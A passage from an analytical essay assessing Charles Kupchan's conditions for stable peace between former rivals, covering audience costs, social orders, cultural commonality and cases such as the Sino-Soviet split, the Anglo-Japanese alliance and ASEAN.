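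The order of events matters most for Kupchan's condition. Military governments settled the dam dispute and opened nuclear cooperation, so rivals can begin to cooperate without democracy. Mutual inspection came only under elected governments. Democracy may have made inspection possible, or inspection may take longer to negotiate than a dam treaty, and one case is not enough to tell which.

### Audience costs

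Part of the case for trusting democracies' promises rests on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down or breaking his word. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which a leader can attack, back down or escalate at each moment. Backing down becomes more damaging the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who is bluffing should therefore give up early, while one who continues reveals that he would rather fight than concede. Many scholars concluded that elected leaders have an advantage, because voters can remove them.

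Jessica Weeks questioned that conclusion in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that most autocrats also depend on people who can remove them, such as party officials or fellow officers. She set out three requirements. The domestic audience must be able and willing to act together against the leader. It must think that backing down after a threat is worse than never making one. And foreigners must be able to see that the leader could lose office.

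The hard part of removing a dictator is acting together, because a minister who moves alone may end up in prison. Each conspirator therefore wants to join only if enough others will. The leader can stop them from coordinating if he personally controls the secret police and senior appointments, as Stalin did. Nikita Khrushchev lacked that control, and in 1964 his colleagues removed him after securing the support of the KGB and majorities in the party's leading bodies. Weeks also points to Argentina's junta, which ousted three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983.

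Weeks tested the argument on militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. If a threat is credible, its target should be less likely to respond with military action. Earlier studies had usually treated autocracies as a single group, but she separated them by how power was organized. She found that democracies were no better at signaling their resolve than most autocracies. The regimes that signaled less effectively were "personalist" dictatorships and certain monarchies, where the leader can keep the elite from organizing, and new democracies and unstable autocracies, where outsiders cannot tell whether the leader is at risk of losing power.

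*Keep Your Enemies Closer* extends her argument with a different mechanism, proposing that even an undemocratic legislature can impose audience costs if candidates have to compete for seats.

Later work has weakened the evidence on both sides. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) pointed out that democracies rarely have disputes over territory, which are especially likely to escalate, so their leaders can choose more carefully where to take a stand. Tests that ignore this may attribute to democratic institutions an effect that comes from facing easier disputes, and Gibler and Hutchison's own tests supported that suspicion. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* tried to estimate audience costs directly rather than infer them from regime type. It found that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries all affected them. Critics who studied individual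 crises since 1945 found hardly any clear examples of audience costs. In their account, leaders avoid threats that would limit their options, and the public cares more about the policy than about whether the leader was consistent.

Kupchan also goes beyond the statistical evidence when he uses this research to explain friendship. The tests concern threats, but his explanation depends on promises. For these he relies on a suggestion by Weeks that leaders are also punished for breaking a promise not to attack. Suppose a ruler values staying in office at 100 and would gain 20 by breaking a promise to keep out of a disputed area. The threat of removal deters him only if breaking the promise raises his risk of losing office by more than 20 percentage points. This assumes that his colleagues object. If they want the territory, taking it may make him more secure in office.

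Argentina illustrates the danger. Its junta had repeatedly changed its leaders, yet it invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and the army removed President Leopoldo Galtieri only after Britain had won the war. His fellow officers could hold him accountable, but they punished him for the defeat rather than the invasion.

In the early phases, while diplomacy remains confidential, autocratic promises could be somewhat more credible than democratic ones. Voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard about, but elite audiences such as generals or politburo members probably know about it and may have approved it. The promises gain this credibility only if the rival knows who else agreed and what those people want.

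### What the condition still explains

Greg Anderson, in the 2012 roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues, objects that institutionalized restraint needs to be specified more clearly. He says it "evidently comes in all shapes and sizes" if it appears in both the Anglo-American and the Sino-Soviet friendships, and asks where it comes from in nondemocratic states. His example is slightly off, since Kupchan counts China and the Soviet Union as states that lacked such restraint, but the complaint is fair. Seva Gunitsky, in the same roundtable, takes the condition to mean roughly liberal democracy, so the two reviewers understand it differently. In his reply, Kupchan concedes that he could have said more about the political circumstances that lead governments to risk conciliation, but he does not define the condition more closely.

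Research on audience costs suggests a more precise test, based on whether senior officials can remove the leader, whether he controls the security services himself, and whether foreigners can tell. Brazil in 1979 looks less like an exception by this standard, because its military presidents served fixed terms and then handed power to a successor. The Soviet Union under Khrushchev would also qualify. The condition would then fit more of Kupchan's successes, but it would predict less, because the Argentine junta would pass too.

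Institutionalized restraint also can't explain the timing of the rapprochement between Brazil and Argentina. Both countries had military governments in 1972 and 1979, but only the 1979 attempt worked. Figueiredo's trouble with his hardliners explains the change better than any constitutional check does.

Domestic checks seem to matter more after the first concessions than in making them. They affect how much a rival can verify and whether a policy outlasts the people who made it. The Argentine–Brazilian agreements survived the end of both dictatorships and the departure of Alfonsín and Sarney, who had staked the most on them personally. An autocrat can show restraint without such checks, but his rival then has to rely on him continuing to see it as in his interest. For a one-party state such as China, it is therefore more useful to ask who could hold the leader to an agreement than whether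 citizens vote.

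## Compatible social orders

Kupchan's second condition, compatible social orders, concerns who holds power and wealth in a society, whereas institutionalized restraint concerns how its government makes and keeps decisions. A leader who wants peace with a neighbor, and whose institutions make his promises credible, may still fail because landowners, industrialists or officials at home expect to lose from closer ties.

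### The three dimensions of a social order

Kupchan compares social orders on three dimensions, and societies can clash on any of them.

| Dimension | What it covers | An example of a clash |
|---|---|---|
| Class | How political power is spread among aristocrats, the middle class and workers | Aristocratic Sweden and more egalitarian Norway, before Swedish reforms |
| Ethnic, racial and religious groups | Which of these groups hold political power | Singapore, with its Chinese majority, and Malay-led Malaysia |
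| Production and trade | Farming or industry, private or state ownership, open or closed markets | The slaveholding South and the industrializing North of the United States |

Social order is distinct from regime type. In the 1850s, Massachusetts and Mississippi both elected their governors and legislatures under the same federal constitution, but Massachusetts had factories and wage labor, while Mississippi's planters held much of their wealth in enslaved people. In the 1820s, Britain had a powerful parliament and Austria had an absolute emperor, but landed aristocrats dominated both countries.

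### How closer ties create opponents

Social order matters most during societal integration, the third of Kupchan's four phases. For example, large landowners might run one country and rely on a tariff against foreign grain, while small farmers across the border own their land and grow grain cheaply. A treaty that demilitarizes the border would not hurt the landowners. But removing the tariff would cut their income, and with open travel their tenants would see a country where farmers own the fields. A joint parliament would let the neighbors vote on land law. The landowners have more to lose at each step, and because they dominate their country's politics, they can usually stop the process.

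Kupchan argues that the same contacts make the dominant groups richer and more secure when the two societies are similar, so those groups support the new friendship. If the societies are incompatible, the dominant groups intervene to halt reconciliation, which can resume only if the societies become more alike. He therefore calls compatible social orders necessary for stable peace. He also calls them "permissive" because they remove an obstacle without giving states a reason to reconcile.

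States with incompatible social orders can still begin to reconcile, because opposition grows as they integrate. Kupchan's cases fit this pattern. He blames clashing social orders for all four failed unions in his study, but for only two of the four failures among shallower relationships. Eight cases are too few to prove much, especially since he classified them himself. But an arms treaty brings few landowners or factory managers into contact, so the United States and China might sign one without provoking this kind of resistance, even though their economies are very different.

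Social orders that are incompatible within a union can be compatible enough for a looser arrangement, as happened with Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore joined Malaysia in 1963, and its Chinese population upset the delicate balance between Malays and Chinese in the new federation. Malaysia expelled it in 1965. Kupchan thinks the dispute was ultimately about the two groups' political power rather than their cultural differences. Yet in 1967 both countries helped found ASEAN, which he counts as a successful security community. Their populations had hardly changed in two years, but as separate states neither had to let the other's citizens vote in its elections.

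### The Sino-Soviet partnership, 1949–1960

The partnership between China and the Soviet Union is the main test of the argument. Communist parties ruled both countries and professed the same doctrine, but within twenty years their armies were fighting on the border.

The alliance between the Soviet Union and Communist China began coolly. In 1945 Joseph Stalin had signed a treaty with the Nationalists, the Chinese Communists' enemies. According to *Explaining Peaceful Change without Democracy* (Koschut 2019), Stalin turned down Mao Zedong several times before agreeing to negotiate an alliance. Their 1950 treaty was aimed at Japan and, by implication, the United States. Stalin lent China $300 million and promised to give up Soviet privileges in two Chinese ports and a railroad, but he demanded joint companies and influence in Manchuria and Xinjiang. He also made China pay for the Soviet equipment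 it used in the Korean War.

Relations improved after Stalin died in 1953. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, visited Beijing in 1954 and expanded aid so much that some of his colleagues doubted the country could afford it. Soviet specialists helped build several hundred enterprises. The number of Soviet advisers in China rose from about 400 in early 1954 to several thousand, working in ministries, military bases and party organizations. Chinese students and workers trained in the Soviet Union. In 1957 Moscow agreed to share nuclear technology that would let China make its own weapons by 1960. Koschut argues that the two countries had formed a security community by then, although he notes that most of these exchanges went one way.

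Relations between China and the Soviet Union began to deteriorate in February 1956, when Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a speech to a Soviet party congress. He had not consulted Mao, and criticism of Stalin threatened Mao's authority as China's unquestioned leader. Mao also regarded Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence with the United States as weakness. Even so, the two governments signed new economic and educational agreements the following year.

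Several disputes followed in 1958. Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivize the countryside and industrialize within a few years, which ended in famine. Moscow proposed a joint submarine fleet and radio stations on Chinese territory, which Mao took as an attempt to undermine Chinese sovereignty. In August, China surprised the Soviet leaders by shelling two islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. They were also increasingly worried by Mao's statement that it would not matter if half of humanity died in a nuclear war. The Soviet Union began to slow the transfer of nuclear technology.

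In April 1960, articles for the ninetieth anniversary of Lenin's birth showed how deep the ideological disagreement between China and the Soviet Union had become. Three months later, Khrushchev recalled every Soviet expert in China. According to Xia in *Roundtable IX 25*, this decision extended the ideological dispute to political relations between the two states.

The military rivalry developed later. In 1961 the two governments were still signing agreements on economic and technical cooperation. But by 1968 the Soviet Union had 22 divisions in Mongolia and along the Chinese border, facing 47 lightly armed Chinese divisions, and in 1969 the two armies clashed on the border.

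### Why the partnership broke down

Kupchan attributes the Sino-Soviet split to social and ideological tension between an industrializing Soviet Union and an agrarian China. The tension led to competition over security only later. He makes the same claim about most failed friendships, but he allows for exceptions, such as the Iroquois Confederation, whose members split over which side to support in the American Revolutionary War.

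The dates partly support Kupchan. Khrushchev's speech came about a decade before the military buildup, and Koschut finds no evidence that either country prepared for war against the other between 1953 and 1960. But the quarrels over the submarine fleet, Taiwan and nuclear technology all came before Moscow recalled its experts. These seem closer to disputes between allies who distrusted each other's judgment than to security competition, so Kupchan's order of events roughly holds. If they do count as security competition, it started while the partnership was still working.

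The historian Lorenz Lüthi also treats ideology as the main cause of the split in *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008), which draws on archives in several formerly communist countries. He argues that in the mid-1950s Mao turned to Stalin's radical economic policies of the 1930s, which Soviet leaders had since abandoned. Khrushchev's attack on Stalin then threatened the model Mao wanted to follow.

*Mao, Khrushchev, and China's Split with the USSR* (Roberts, Levine and colleagues, 2010), a forum on Lüthi's book, shows that other historians admire his research but doubt his conclusion. Priscilla Roberts thinks Mao mainly wanted to protect his own power. She notes that by Lüthi's account, Mao began reading Marx's and Stalin's economic works only in October 1958, when the Great Leap was already under way. He may therefore have used the doctrine to justify policies he had already chosen. Péter Vámos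 sees ideology as practically the only weapon Mao had against a stronger partner. Vámos thinks the underlying causes of the split were China's economic problems, struggles within its leadership, disputes over sovereignty and the inequality of the alliance.

Steven Levine, another contributor, doubts that anyone can separate Mao's sincere beliefs from his tactical use of them. He puts more weight on Leninist politics, which had taught both Communist parties to dominate rather than compromise, and on the two leaders' personal rule. When Khrushchev came to Beijing in July 1958, Mao humiliated him by holding their summit in a swimming pool. Levine suggests "Mao-Soviet split" would be a more accurate name than "Sino-Soviet split".

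The balance of power does not easily explain when the Sino-Soviet alliance ended. If the alliance existed to counter the United States, it should have lasted while both countries still regarded the United States as a threat. The historian Chen Jian concluded that the split served neither country's interests. Unequal power helps explain why Mao reacted so strongly to the idea of Soviet facilities on Chinese soil, but many unequal alliances last.

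Kupchan's mechanism requires a dominant group that closer ties would harm, and China's leaders do not fit that description well. Roberts points out that Zhou Enlai, Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping all tried at various times to improve relations with Moscow. Mao had the most to lose. Because the Chinese and Soviet parties belonged to one movement, a speech in Moscow could weaken him in Beijing, which it could hardly have done if China had kept its distance. Integration created an opponent, as Kupchan's theory predicts, but that opponent was a ruler protecting his position rather than a social class.

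Later events also count against the emphasis on farming and industry. Mao's successors began to repair relations with the Soviet Union a few years after his death in 1976, and Deng received the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Beijing in 1989. China was still much more rural than the Soviet Union, and its market reforms had made the two economies less alike in some ways. Kupchan could reply that the two countries were by then merely coexisting, without thousands of advisers in each other's ministries. That reply would fit his theory, but it would also mean that large differences in social order need not prevent a calmer relationship.

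### Egypt and Syria, the American Civil War and Germany

The United Arab Republic fits the mechanism better, because it is easy to identify who lost from integration and how they responded. Egypt and Syria formed the union in 1958 under Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. His government extended land reform and later nationalization to Syria, at the expense of landowners and business families, and Syrian officers came under Egyptian command. In Kupchan's account, Egypt alienated all of Syria's elite groups, and they supported the military coup that ended the union in 1961. But some of their anger may have been at Egyptian domination, which Syrians could have resented even if the two societies had been alike.

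The American Civil War shows that two social orders can become less compatible over time. For several decades, a rough political balance between North and South contained their differences over slavery and industry. Westward expansion and the North's faster growth in population and wealth upset that balance. Southern planters, whose position depended on slavery, could no longer count on blocking hostile federal policies, and eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861. Kupchan cites the war as evidence that democracy does not guarantee peace between clashing societies, since both sides had elected governments.

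Societies can also converge. In the early nineteenth century, differing interests held back integration between the more commercial states of northern Germany and the more agrarian states of the south. Kupchan argues that the interests of the two elites grew closer as commerce spread south, which helped make unification possible in 1871. Prussia's victory over Austria and its annexations in 1866 also contributed.

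The effect of social order is similarly hard to isolate in the Anglo-American case. Political reform in Britain strengthened Parliament, which increased institutionalized restraint. It also weakened the aristocracy, which had been a stronghold of anti-American feeling. Reform in Sweden also changed both conditions at once, before the country reconciled with Norway. Since institutionalized restraint and social compatibility improved together, neither case can show which mattered more.

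### Judging compatibility in advance

An observer in 1950 could reasonably have called China and the Soviet Union compatible. Communist parties controlled both states, opposed private ownership of industry and wanted to build the same kind of society. But the observer could also have called them incompatible, because most Chinese were peasants while the Soviet Union was a major industrial power. Kupchan's three dimensions don't provide a way to weigh these facts against each other.

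Roberts reports that contemporaries disagreed too, with the American secretary of state Dean Acheson expecting a break from the start and some Western officials doubting for years that the split was real. Koschut criticizes Kupchan for explaining the partnership's growth almost entirely by ideological convergence. If ideological differences also explain its collapse, the theory needs a way to measure ideology that doesn't depend on how well the two governments were getting along.

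Kupchan's descriptions of the Concert of Europe vary in a similar way. In one chapter he emphasizes that aristocrats dominated all five members, and in another he refers to their "diverse social orders," a phrase that Seva Gunitsky quotes in the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the first helps explain why the Concert succeeded, while Kupchan would normally expect diverse social orders to lead to failure.

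A fairer test would identify the dominant groups in each society beforehand, choose a specific step toward integration and estimate what each group would gain or lose from it. In 1958 it would probably have predicted that Syrian landowners and business families would resist a union that brought land reform and nationalization. It would have worked less well for China, where the outcome depended on how Mao saw his own position. It would also give different answers for different steps, as the experience of Singapore and Malaysia suggests it should.

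### Similar or complementary?

Kupchan treats similar social orders as compatible, but compatibility depends on how closer ties would affect the groups in power, which is a separate question from whether the two societies have similar features. In the same roundtable, Stacie Goddard summarizes the condition first as "shared social orders" and then as "complementary" domestic, economic and social systems, although things that complement each other are usually different.

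The political scientist Stephen Rock built an argument on that difference in *Why Peace Breaks Out* (1989), which examined four relationships among the United States, Britain, Germany and France between 1895 and 1914. As Kupchan summarizes the argument, rivals reconcile more easily when their economies differ. For example, a country that grows cotton and one that spins it both gain from trade, while two countries that spin it compete for customers. Rock applied the same reasoning to strategy and expected a naval power and a land power to have fewer conflicts than two land powers. But he thought rivals also needed similar political systems and ideologies to reconcile.

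European integration supports Rock on one point, that similar economies can produce opponents too. The French and West German companies that resisted pooling coal and steel were in the same business.

The American Civil War is a problem for Rock's economic argument. Northern mills bought Southern cotton, so the two economies complemented each other, but the trade did not prevent war. Both sides profited from cotton, though it also enriched the planters whose power the North increasingly opposed. The Sino-Soviet split poses the same problem, since China could trade farm products and raw materials for Soviet machinery. Rock could explain that split by the growing ideological differences, which his theory also counts as an obstacle to peace.

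Both arguments can be right if they apply to different kinds of relationships. Rock studied great powers that kept separate governments and economies, and such states can profit from their differences without changing their social orders. Members of a union have to agree on one set of tariffs, property laws and voting rules, so they must decide whose rules will prevail wherever they differ.

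## Cultural commonality and shared identity

Kupchan's third condition is cultural commonality. Without it, two societies can have similar elites and compatible economies and still see each other as too foreign to befriend.

Two peoples can feel culturally alike, mainly in ethnicity, race and religion, while they are still rivals. Shared identity, the sense of "we" in a security community, comes later. In the nineteenth century, Norway and Sweden were both Lutheran countries with closely related languages, but Norwegians defined themselves largely against Sweden. Today both peoples call themselves Nordic. The two cultures were alike throughout, so their likeness can't explain why the countries reconciled when they did. At most, it made a common identity easier to build once political conditions allowed one.

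### Where each enters the process

Cultural commonality matters in the first and last of Kupchan's four phases. In the first, it guides a government's choice of which enemy to approach, because it gives each side an early hint that the other might respond well. In the last, the two sides draw on it to build a new narrative. They form a shared identity only in this last phase, and only if their relationship goes beyond rapprochement.

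Kupchan takes part of his explanation from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who distinguished two kinds of solidarity. *Mechanical* solidarity holds together people who resemble each other, such as villagers who all farm and worship in the same way. *Organic* solidarity holds together people who do different things and need each other's work, as in a city. Durkheim thought that people must come together through likeness before they can specialize. Kupchan regards a new friendship between states as a simple community held together by likeness, in which trade builds loyalty only if the two peoples already feel some affinity.

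It is less clear how strong a claim Kupchan is making. In the book he calls cultural commonality a necessary condition, but in his 2010 talk he said only that countries with similar cultures "find it easier to get to yes." The weaker claim could hold despite many exceptions, and it fits the rest of his evidence better.

### Why language counts for little

Kupchan finds that language differences did not prevent peace in the Concert of Europe, the European Community or ASEAN. He also cites the Swiss, who spoke French, German and Romansh. They fought five civil wars after their first alliance of 1291, but not over language. The main division was at first between town and country, and later between Protestants and Catholics, because artisans and merchants converted while farmers stayed Catholic.

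The Swiss example is weaker than it seems because nearly all the full members of the old confederation spoke German until 1798. The war of 1847 is better evidence, since it had French-speaking cantons on both sides. Kupchan also names Belgium and Canada as unions that cultural and linguistic diversity has made less stable, and both divide mainly by language. Language may therefore matter little between sovereign states, whose diplomats can use interpreters, but much more inside a union, where citizens need schools, courts and a parliament that use a language they understand.

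### How far likeness can be made

Kupchan accepts that politics can create or destroy a sense of likeness. Europe's Catholics and Protestants killed each other for generations and now mostly live together without thinking about their religious difference. In the 1990s, Yugoslavs lost an identity that many of them had held for decades.

Kupchan argues that there are limits, relying on Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist who studied nationalism. In Gellner's account, industrial societies mix people by moving them between places and jobs, which evens out many differences over time. But some traits, which he called "entropy-resistant," stay concentrated in one part of society. He imagined a country in which some people are blue and most of the blue people are poor. The poor in general might lose their accents and manners as they rose, but others could still identify a blue person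 at sight, so color could go on dividing the society after the other differences had faded.

Kupchan extends the idea from groups within one society to whole peoples. He writes that it was hard to convince the French that they share a heritage with Germans, and that it would be far harder to convince them of an affinity with Turks. He also notes that the United States formed a security community with Canada faster and more fully than with Mexico, and argues that ethnic differences played a major role in this. But Mexico was also much poorer than Canada and had lost about half its territory to the United States in 1848.

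Gellner's idea of resistant traits would be more useful if observers could use it to identify those traits beforehand. Religion divided Europeans for centuries and then largely stopped doing so, but it became a dividing line again in Yugoslavia. An observer who knows only that two peoples differ in religion can't tell from Gellner's idea whether that difference will divide them.

### Kupchan and Huntington

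The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order* (1996) that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilizations. Kupchan reads him as saying that different civilizations are destined to clash. Kupchan himself argues that cultural similarity helps states become friends, which does not imply that cultural difference makes them fight. His claim would be contradicted if two culturally different countries became close friends, but not if they lived side by side for centuries without a war.

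Kupchan's practical advice is closer to Huntington's than his theory is. Kupchan thinks zones of peace should follow cultural boundaries. He suggests that Turkey's natural partners may be in the Middle East rather than the European Union, and that China and Japan might anchor an East Asian community better than the United States could. Huntington ended his book by recommending an international order based on civilizations. Greg Anderson, in the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues, thinks Kupchan's theory comes "pretty close" to the clash of civilizations.

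Kupchan and Huntington also disagree about which countries are culturally similar. Huntington put Japan in a civilization of its own, separate from China's. Since the two scholars classify this pair so differently, a government looking for a culturally similar partner won't find an objective list of candidates.

### Britain and Japan, 1902–1923

Kupchan's main example of a friendship that failed because of cultural difference is the alliance between Britain and Japan. The two governments signed it in January 1902 because both feared Russia, Britain mainly in China and Japan mainly in Korea. Each promised to stay neutral if the other fought one power in East Asia, and to enter the war if a second power joined the enemy. When Japan went to war with Russia in 1904, that promise gave France, Russia's ally, a strong reason to stay out. In 1905 Britain and Japan extended the alliance to India and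 agreed that each would fight alongside the other if even one power attacked.

Race complicated the Anglo-Japanese relationship throughout. Best (2020), in *British engagement with Japan, 1854-1922*, describes an "unlikely alliance" and highlights British ambivalence about race and supposed European superiority. But the alliance gave Japan a recognized place among the great powers. Heere (2019), in *Empire Ascendant*, finds that it also worked against talk of a "yellow peril," the fear that Asian peoples would overwhelm the West.

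Britain's settler colonies were less welcoming. Australia adopted a law in 1901 that kept out most Asian immigrants, and in 1907 a mob in Vancouver attacked the Chinese and Japanese districts. Bullard's *Race, nation, and Empire* describes how many Australian officials, officers and citizens considered Japan the main threat to their country, even though it was an ally and its navy helped protect Australia during the First World War.

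Japan entered the First World War on Britain's side in 1914 and captured the German base at Tsingtao, in China, and the German islands in the North Pacific. The following year it alarmed the British by presenting China with the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan extensive control there. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan asked for a statement of racial equality in the Covenant of the League of Nations. Most delegates on the commission drafting the Covenant voted for it, but Australia's prime minister, Billy Hughes, fought it and Britain did not support it. Woodrow Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that the proposal needed a unanimous vote.

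At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a treaty among Britain, Japan, the United States and France replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance. The four countries promised to respect each other's Pacific islands and to consult about disputes, but not to defend each other. The alliance formally ended in August 1923. Britain and Japan went to war in December 1941.

Kupchan says Britain let its friendship with Japan fail partly because the British never felt as comfortable with the Japanese as with their "Anglo-Saxon brethren" in America. But it is questionable whether the two countries were ever close friends. *The 'ghost' of the Anglo-Japanese Alliance* traces the belief in a particularly close partnership to the interwar British right, which used the memory of the alliance to attack internationalism. The case arguably doesn't belong in Kupchan's study, because he leaves out most alliances against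 a specific enemy. This one was directed against Russia and later Germany, and it soon lost both enemies. Japan defeated Russia in 1905, Britain settled its own disputes with Russia in 1907, and the German threat in East Asia disappeared in the First World War.

### Race or American pressure?

Stacie Goddard, in the same roundtable, offers a simpler explanation: Britain dropped Japan to accommodate the United States. Good evidence supports this. In 1911 London had already insisted on a clause meant to spare it from fighting the Americans on Japan's behalf. According to an essay from the North American Conference on British Studies, several government departments debated the alliance in its last years and repeatedly concluded that Japan might become a threat later, but the United States was the more pressing problem. The Americans had warned that renewal would be "disastrous." Britain then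 tried to keep both partners through a three-way agreement, which it would hardly have done if it had simply wanted to be rid of Japan.

War on the Rocks' *A Tale of Two Hegemons* argues that the Washington naval treaties were fundamentally meant to prevent competition between Britain and the United States. By 1922 the British government worried more about American power than about Japanese power, and Britain could not afford to match American shipbuilding.

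Britain's dominions disagreed about renewing the alliance at the Imperial Conference of 1921. Canada's prime minister, Arthur Meighen, led the opposition because he feared a quarrel with Washington. Australia's prime minister, Hughes, who had fought the racial equality clause two years earlier, wanted to renew it because he distrusted Japan and preferred to have it bound by a treaty. If racial feeling had directly determined policy, Australia should have been the first to oppose renewal.

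Race may still be an indirect part of the explanation. Búzás (2013) argues in *The Color of Threat* that racial difference makes another state look more threatening and racial similarity makes it look less so, and he uses the end of the alliance to illustrate the theory. American pressure alone does not explain why Britain gave way when it could have kept Japan as a counterweight to the stronger US Navy, and the theory addresses that question. American hostility to Japan was also partly racial, as California's laws against Japanese landowners suggest, so even British ministers who cared only about strategy would have been responding to American prejudice.

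It is harder for Búzás to explain why British officials saw the United States as the bigger problem despite the two countries' likeness. Strategy seems to explain the decision of 1921 better than race does, but race helps explain why, after twenty years of alliance, so few people in Britain or Japan were willing to defend it.

### Telling a cause from a decoration

Goddard regards Anglo-Saxon rhetoric as a "decorative sprinkling" on Britain's strategic retreat, and also points out that Kupchan gives culture a very different role in the Japanese case. Britain's need to reduce its commitments should have preserved its friendship with Japan too, but Kupchan treats race as decisive there. A theory that uses culture only when strategy predicts the wrong outcome can fit almost any outcome.

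Comparing what leaders said in public with what they wrote in private can help show whether a sense of kinship influenced their decisions or only helped justify them. A minister who wants to win public support for a retreat will talk about kinship in speeches. If he also uses kinship in confidential papers to argue that the Americans will keep a bargain, it is more likely to have affected his decision. In *The Anglo-American Relationship*, Sharath examines private correspondence alongside public statements to see where ideas about race influenced leaders during crises between 1890 and 1910. Private letters are much better evidence than newspaper editorials, but they are not conclusive, because people also rationalize to their friends.

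Cultural likeness and strategy sometimes favored different partners. Within about a decade, Britain conciliated the United States, allied with Japan, and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Only the United States was Anglo-Saxon, so likeness did not determine whom Britain approached. Britain's friendship with France lasted without any story of common ancestry.

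Germany is the most awkward case for Kupchan. It was largely Protestant, its emperor was Queen Victoria's grandson, and many Victorians believed that the English and Germans belonged to one "Teutonic" race. In 1899 the British minister Joseph Chamberlain publicly proposed an understanding among Britain, Germany and the United States on those grounds. Despite this story of kinship, Britain and Germany were at war fifteen years later.

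A third kind of evidence is how a government reacts when a similar and a dissimilar state do the same thing. Britain tolerated American naval expansion but treated Germany's as a danger. *Safe Passage*, a talk at the Henry Jackson Society, credits a sense of sameness with giving Britain and the United States room to compromise in crises. But the German fleet was across the North Sea and the American one across the Atlantic, a difference that would have mattered to British naval planners regardless of culture. A sense of shared Anglo-Saxon identity probably made concessions to Washington easier to defend and repeat, but it is much harder to show that Britain would have acted differently in 1896 without it.

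### Other accounts of how a "we" forms

If cultural similarity helps only modestly, a shared identity must come largely from something else. Karl Deutsch thought that communication and commerce not only produced peace but also gave people a "we feeling" that led them to consider one another's interests. He thought they also needed compatible values and governments that responded to each other, but he gave common ancestry no special role.

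Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett, who revived Deutsch's subject in *Security Communities* (1998), thought contact alone was not enough to create a security community. In their account, a *nascent* community forms when states face a common threat or other shared problem and begin to meet more often. It becomes *ascendant* as institutions grow and members learn from them to see their situation differently, which Adler and Barnett call social learning. In a *mature* community, members trust each other and share an identity. A regular meeting of defense ministers, for example, matters more for whether it changes their view of what their neighbors want than for how long they talk.

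Bruce Cronin's *Community Under Anarchy* (1999) is closer to Kupchan, since it requires some shared characteristic at the start, though this can be a region or a form of government as well as an ethnicity. The characteristic must also be exclusive, so that members can tell themselves from outsiders, and the states must benefit from depending on each other. Cronin's theory therefore allows peoples of different religions and ancestry to form a shared identity if they have another exclusive characteristic in common.

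Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein add that a powerful state's view of who shares its identity can determine what kind of alliance it forms. In a 2002 article, they examine why the United States created NATO for Europe but relied mostly on separate alliances in Asia. The Southeast Asian pact it set up in 1954 was multilateral but carried a much weaker promise of defense. They argue that differences in power and threat can't fully explain this contrast, and that American officials saw Europeans as equals in a common civilization and Asians as alien and inferior. The boundaries of the North Atlantic community were flexible, however, since Italy, which has no Atlantic coast, was a founding member of NATO, and Muslim-majority Turkey joined in 1952. Asian governments also had their own reasons to avoid a joint pact, especially one that included Japan so soon after it had occupied their countries.

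### ASEAN

ASEAN is the best test of these accounts because its five founders had so little in common when they formed it in 1967. Indonesia and Malaysia are mostly Muslim, the Philippines is mostly Catholic, Thailand is mostly Buddhist, and Singapore has a Chinese majority. Kupchan is inconsistent about such groups. He writes that successful security communities "tend to be culturally homogenous," but a few pages later he writes that culturally diverse states are more likely to form security communities than unions, citing ASEAN as an example. His main evidence that culture mattered in ASEAN is that it kept out Australia and New Zealand because most of their people were not of Asian descent.

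That exclusion fits Cronin's theory at least as well. The founders shared a region and a recent experience of foreign domination, and they defined membership by both. Seva Gunitsky, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks anticommunism and fear of Indonesia had more to do with ASEAN's origins than culture did. The members then developed shared habits rather than a common culture. They consulted constantly, decided by consensus, stayed out of each other's domestic affairs, and in 1976 signed a treaty renouncing force among themselves. ASEAN has since grown to eleven members, most recently adding Timor-Leste in October 2025, and its official motto includes "One Identity."

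Gunitsky doubted in 2012 that ASEAN was a security community at all, citing border clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, which had joined ASEAN in 1999. Events in 2025 strengthened his case. A Cambodian soldier died in a skirmish in May. In July the two armies fought for five days with artillery and rockets, and Thailand used fighter jets. Dozens died and hundreds of thousands fled. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, hosted the ceasefire talks, but US President Donald Trump had also threatened to hold up trade deals with both countries. Thailand and Cambodia signed a fuller agreement in October, but Thailand suspended it in November after a landmine wounded its soldiers. Heavy fighting in December lasted almost three weeks before another ceasefire.

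The fighting also counts against the idea that cultural similarity predicts peace. Thailand and Cambodia are among the most similar countries in ASEAN. Both are Theravada Buddhist monarchies, and their art, court ritual and scripts have common roots. Some of the disputed sites are ancient Khmer temples that nationalists on both sides claim. Deutsch's account fits the case little better, since the two countries traded heavily and hundreds of thousands of Cambodians worked in Thailand. Adler and Barnett's stages fit more easily, because ASEAN could have spent decades as an ascendant community without becoming a mature one.

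A phone call from June 2025 suggests how shallow the shared identity between Thailand and Cambodia was. Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, tried to calm the dispute with Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader and an old friend of her family. She called him "uncle" and described a Thai army commander as on the opposing side. Hun Sen released the recording, Thai nationalists were furious, and a court removed her from office in August. The two ruling families had talked like family for years, but the Thai army and much of the public had never accepted the relationship.

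## Does the Concert of Europe fit the theory?

The Concert of Europe is the only group in Kupchan's study made up entirely of great powers. ASEAN's founders were small and middle powers, and many of his other cases involve only two countries. The Concert's members kept the peace for decades despite having very different systems of government, so it is the best historical evidence on whether such differences prevent restraint.

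### Kupchan's account

Kupchan divides the five powers by regime type. Britain and France were liberalizing and wanted to consolidate constitutional monarchy, while the rulers of Austria, Prussia and Russia were determined to keep absolute power. He thinks the aristocracy's dominance in all five countries offset this difference, as did the powers' agreement not to interfere in one another's domestic affairs.

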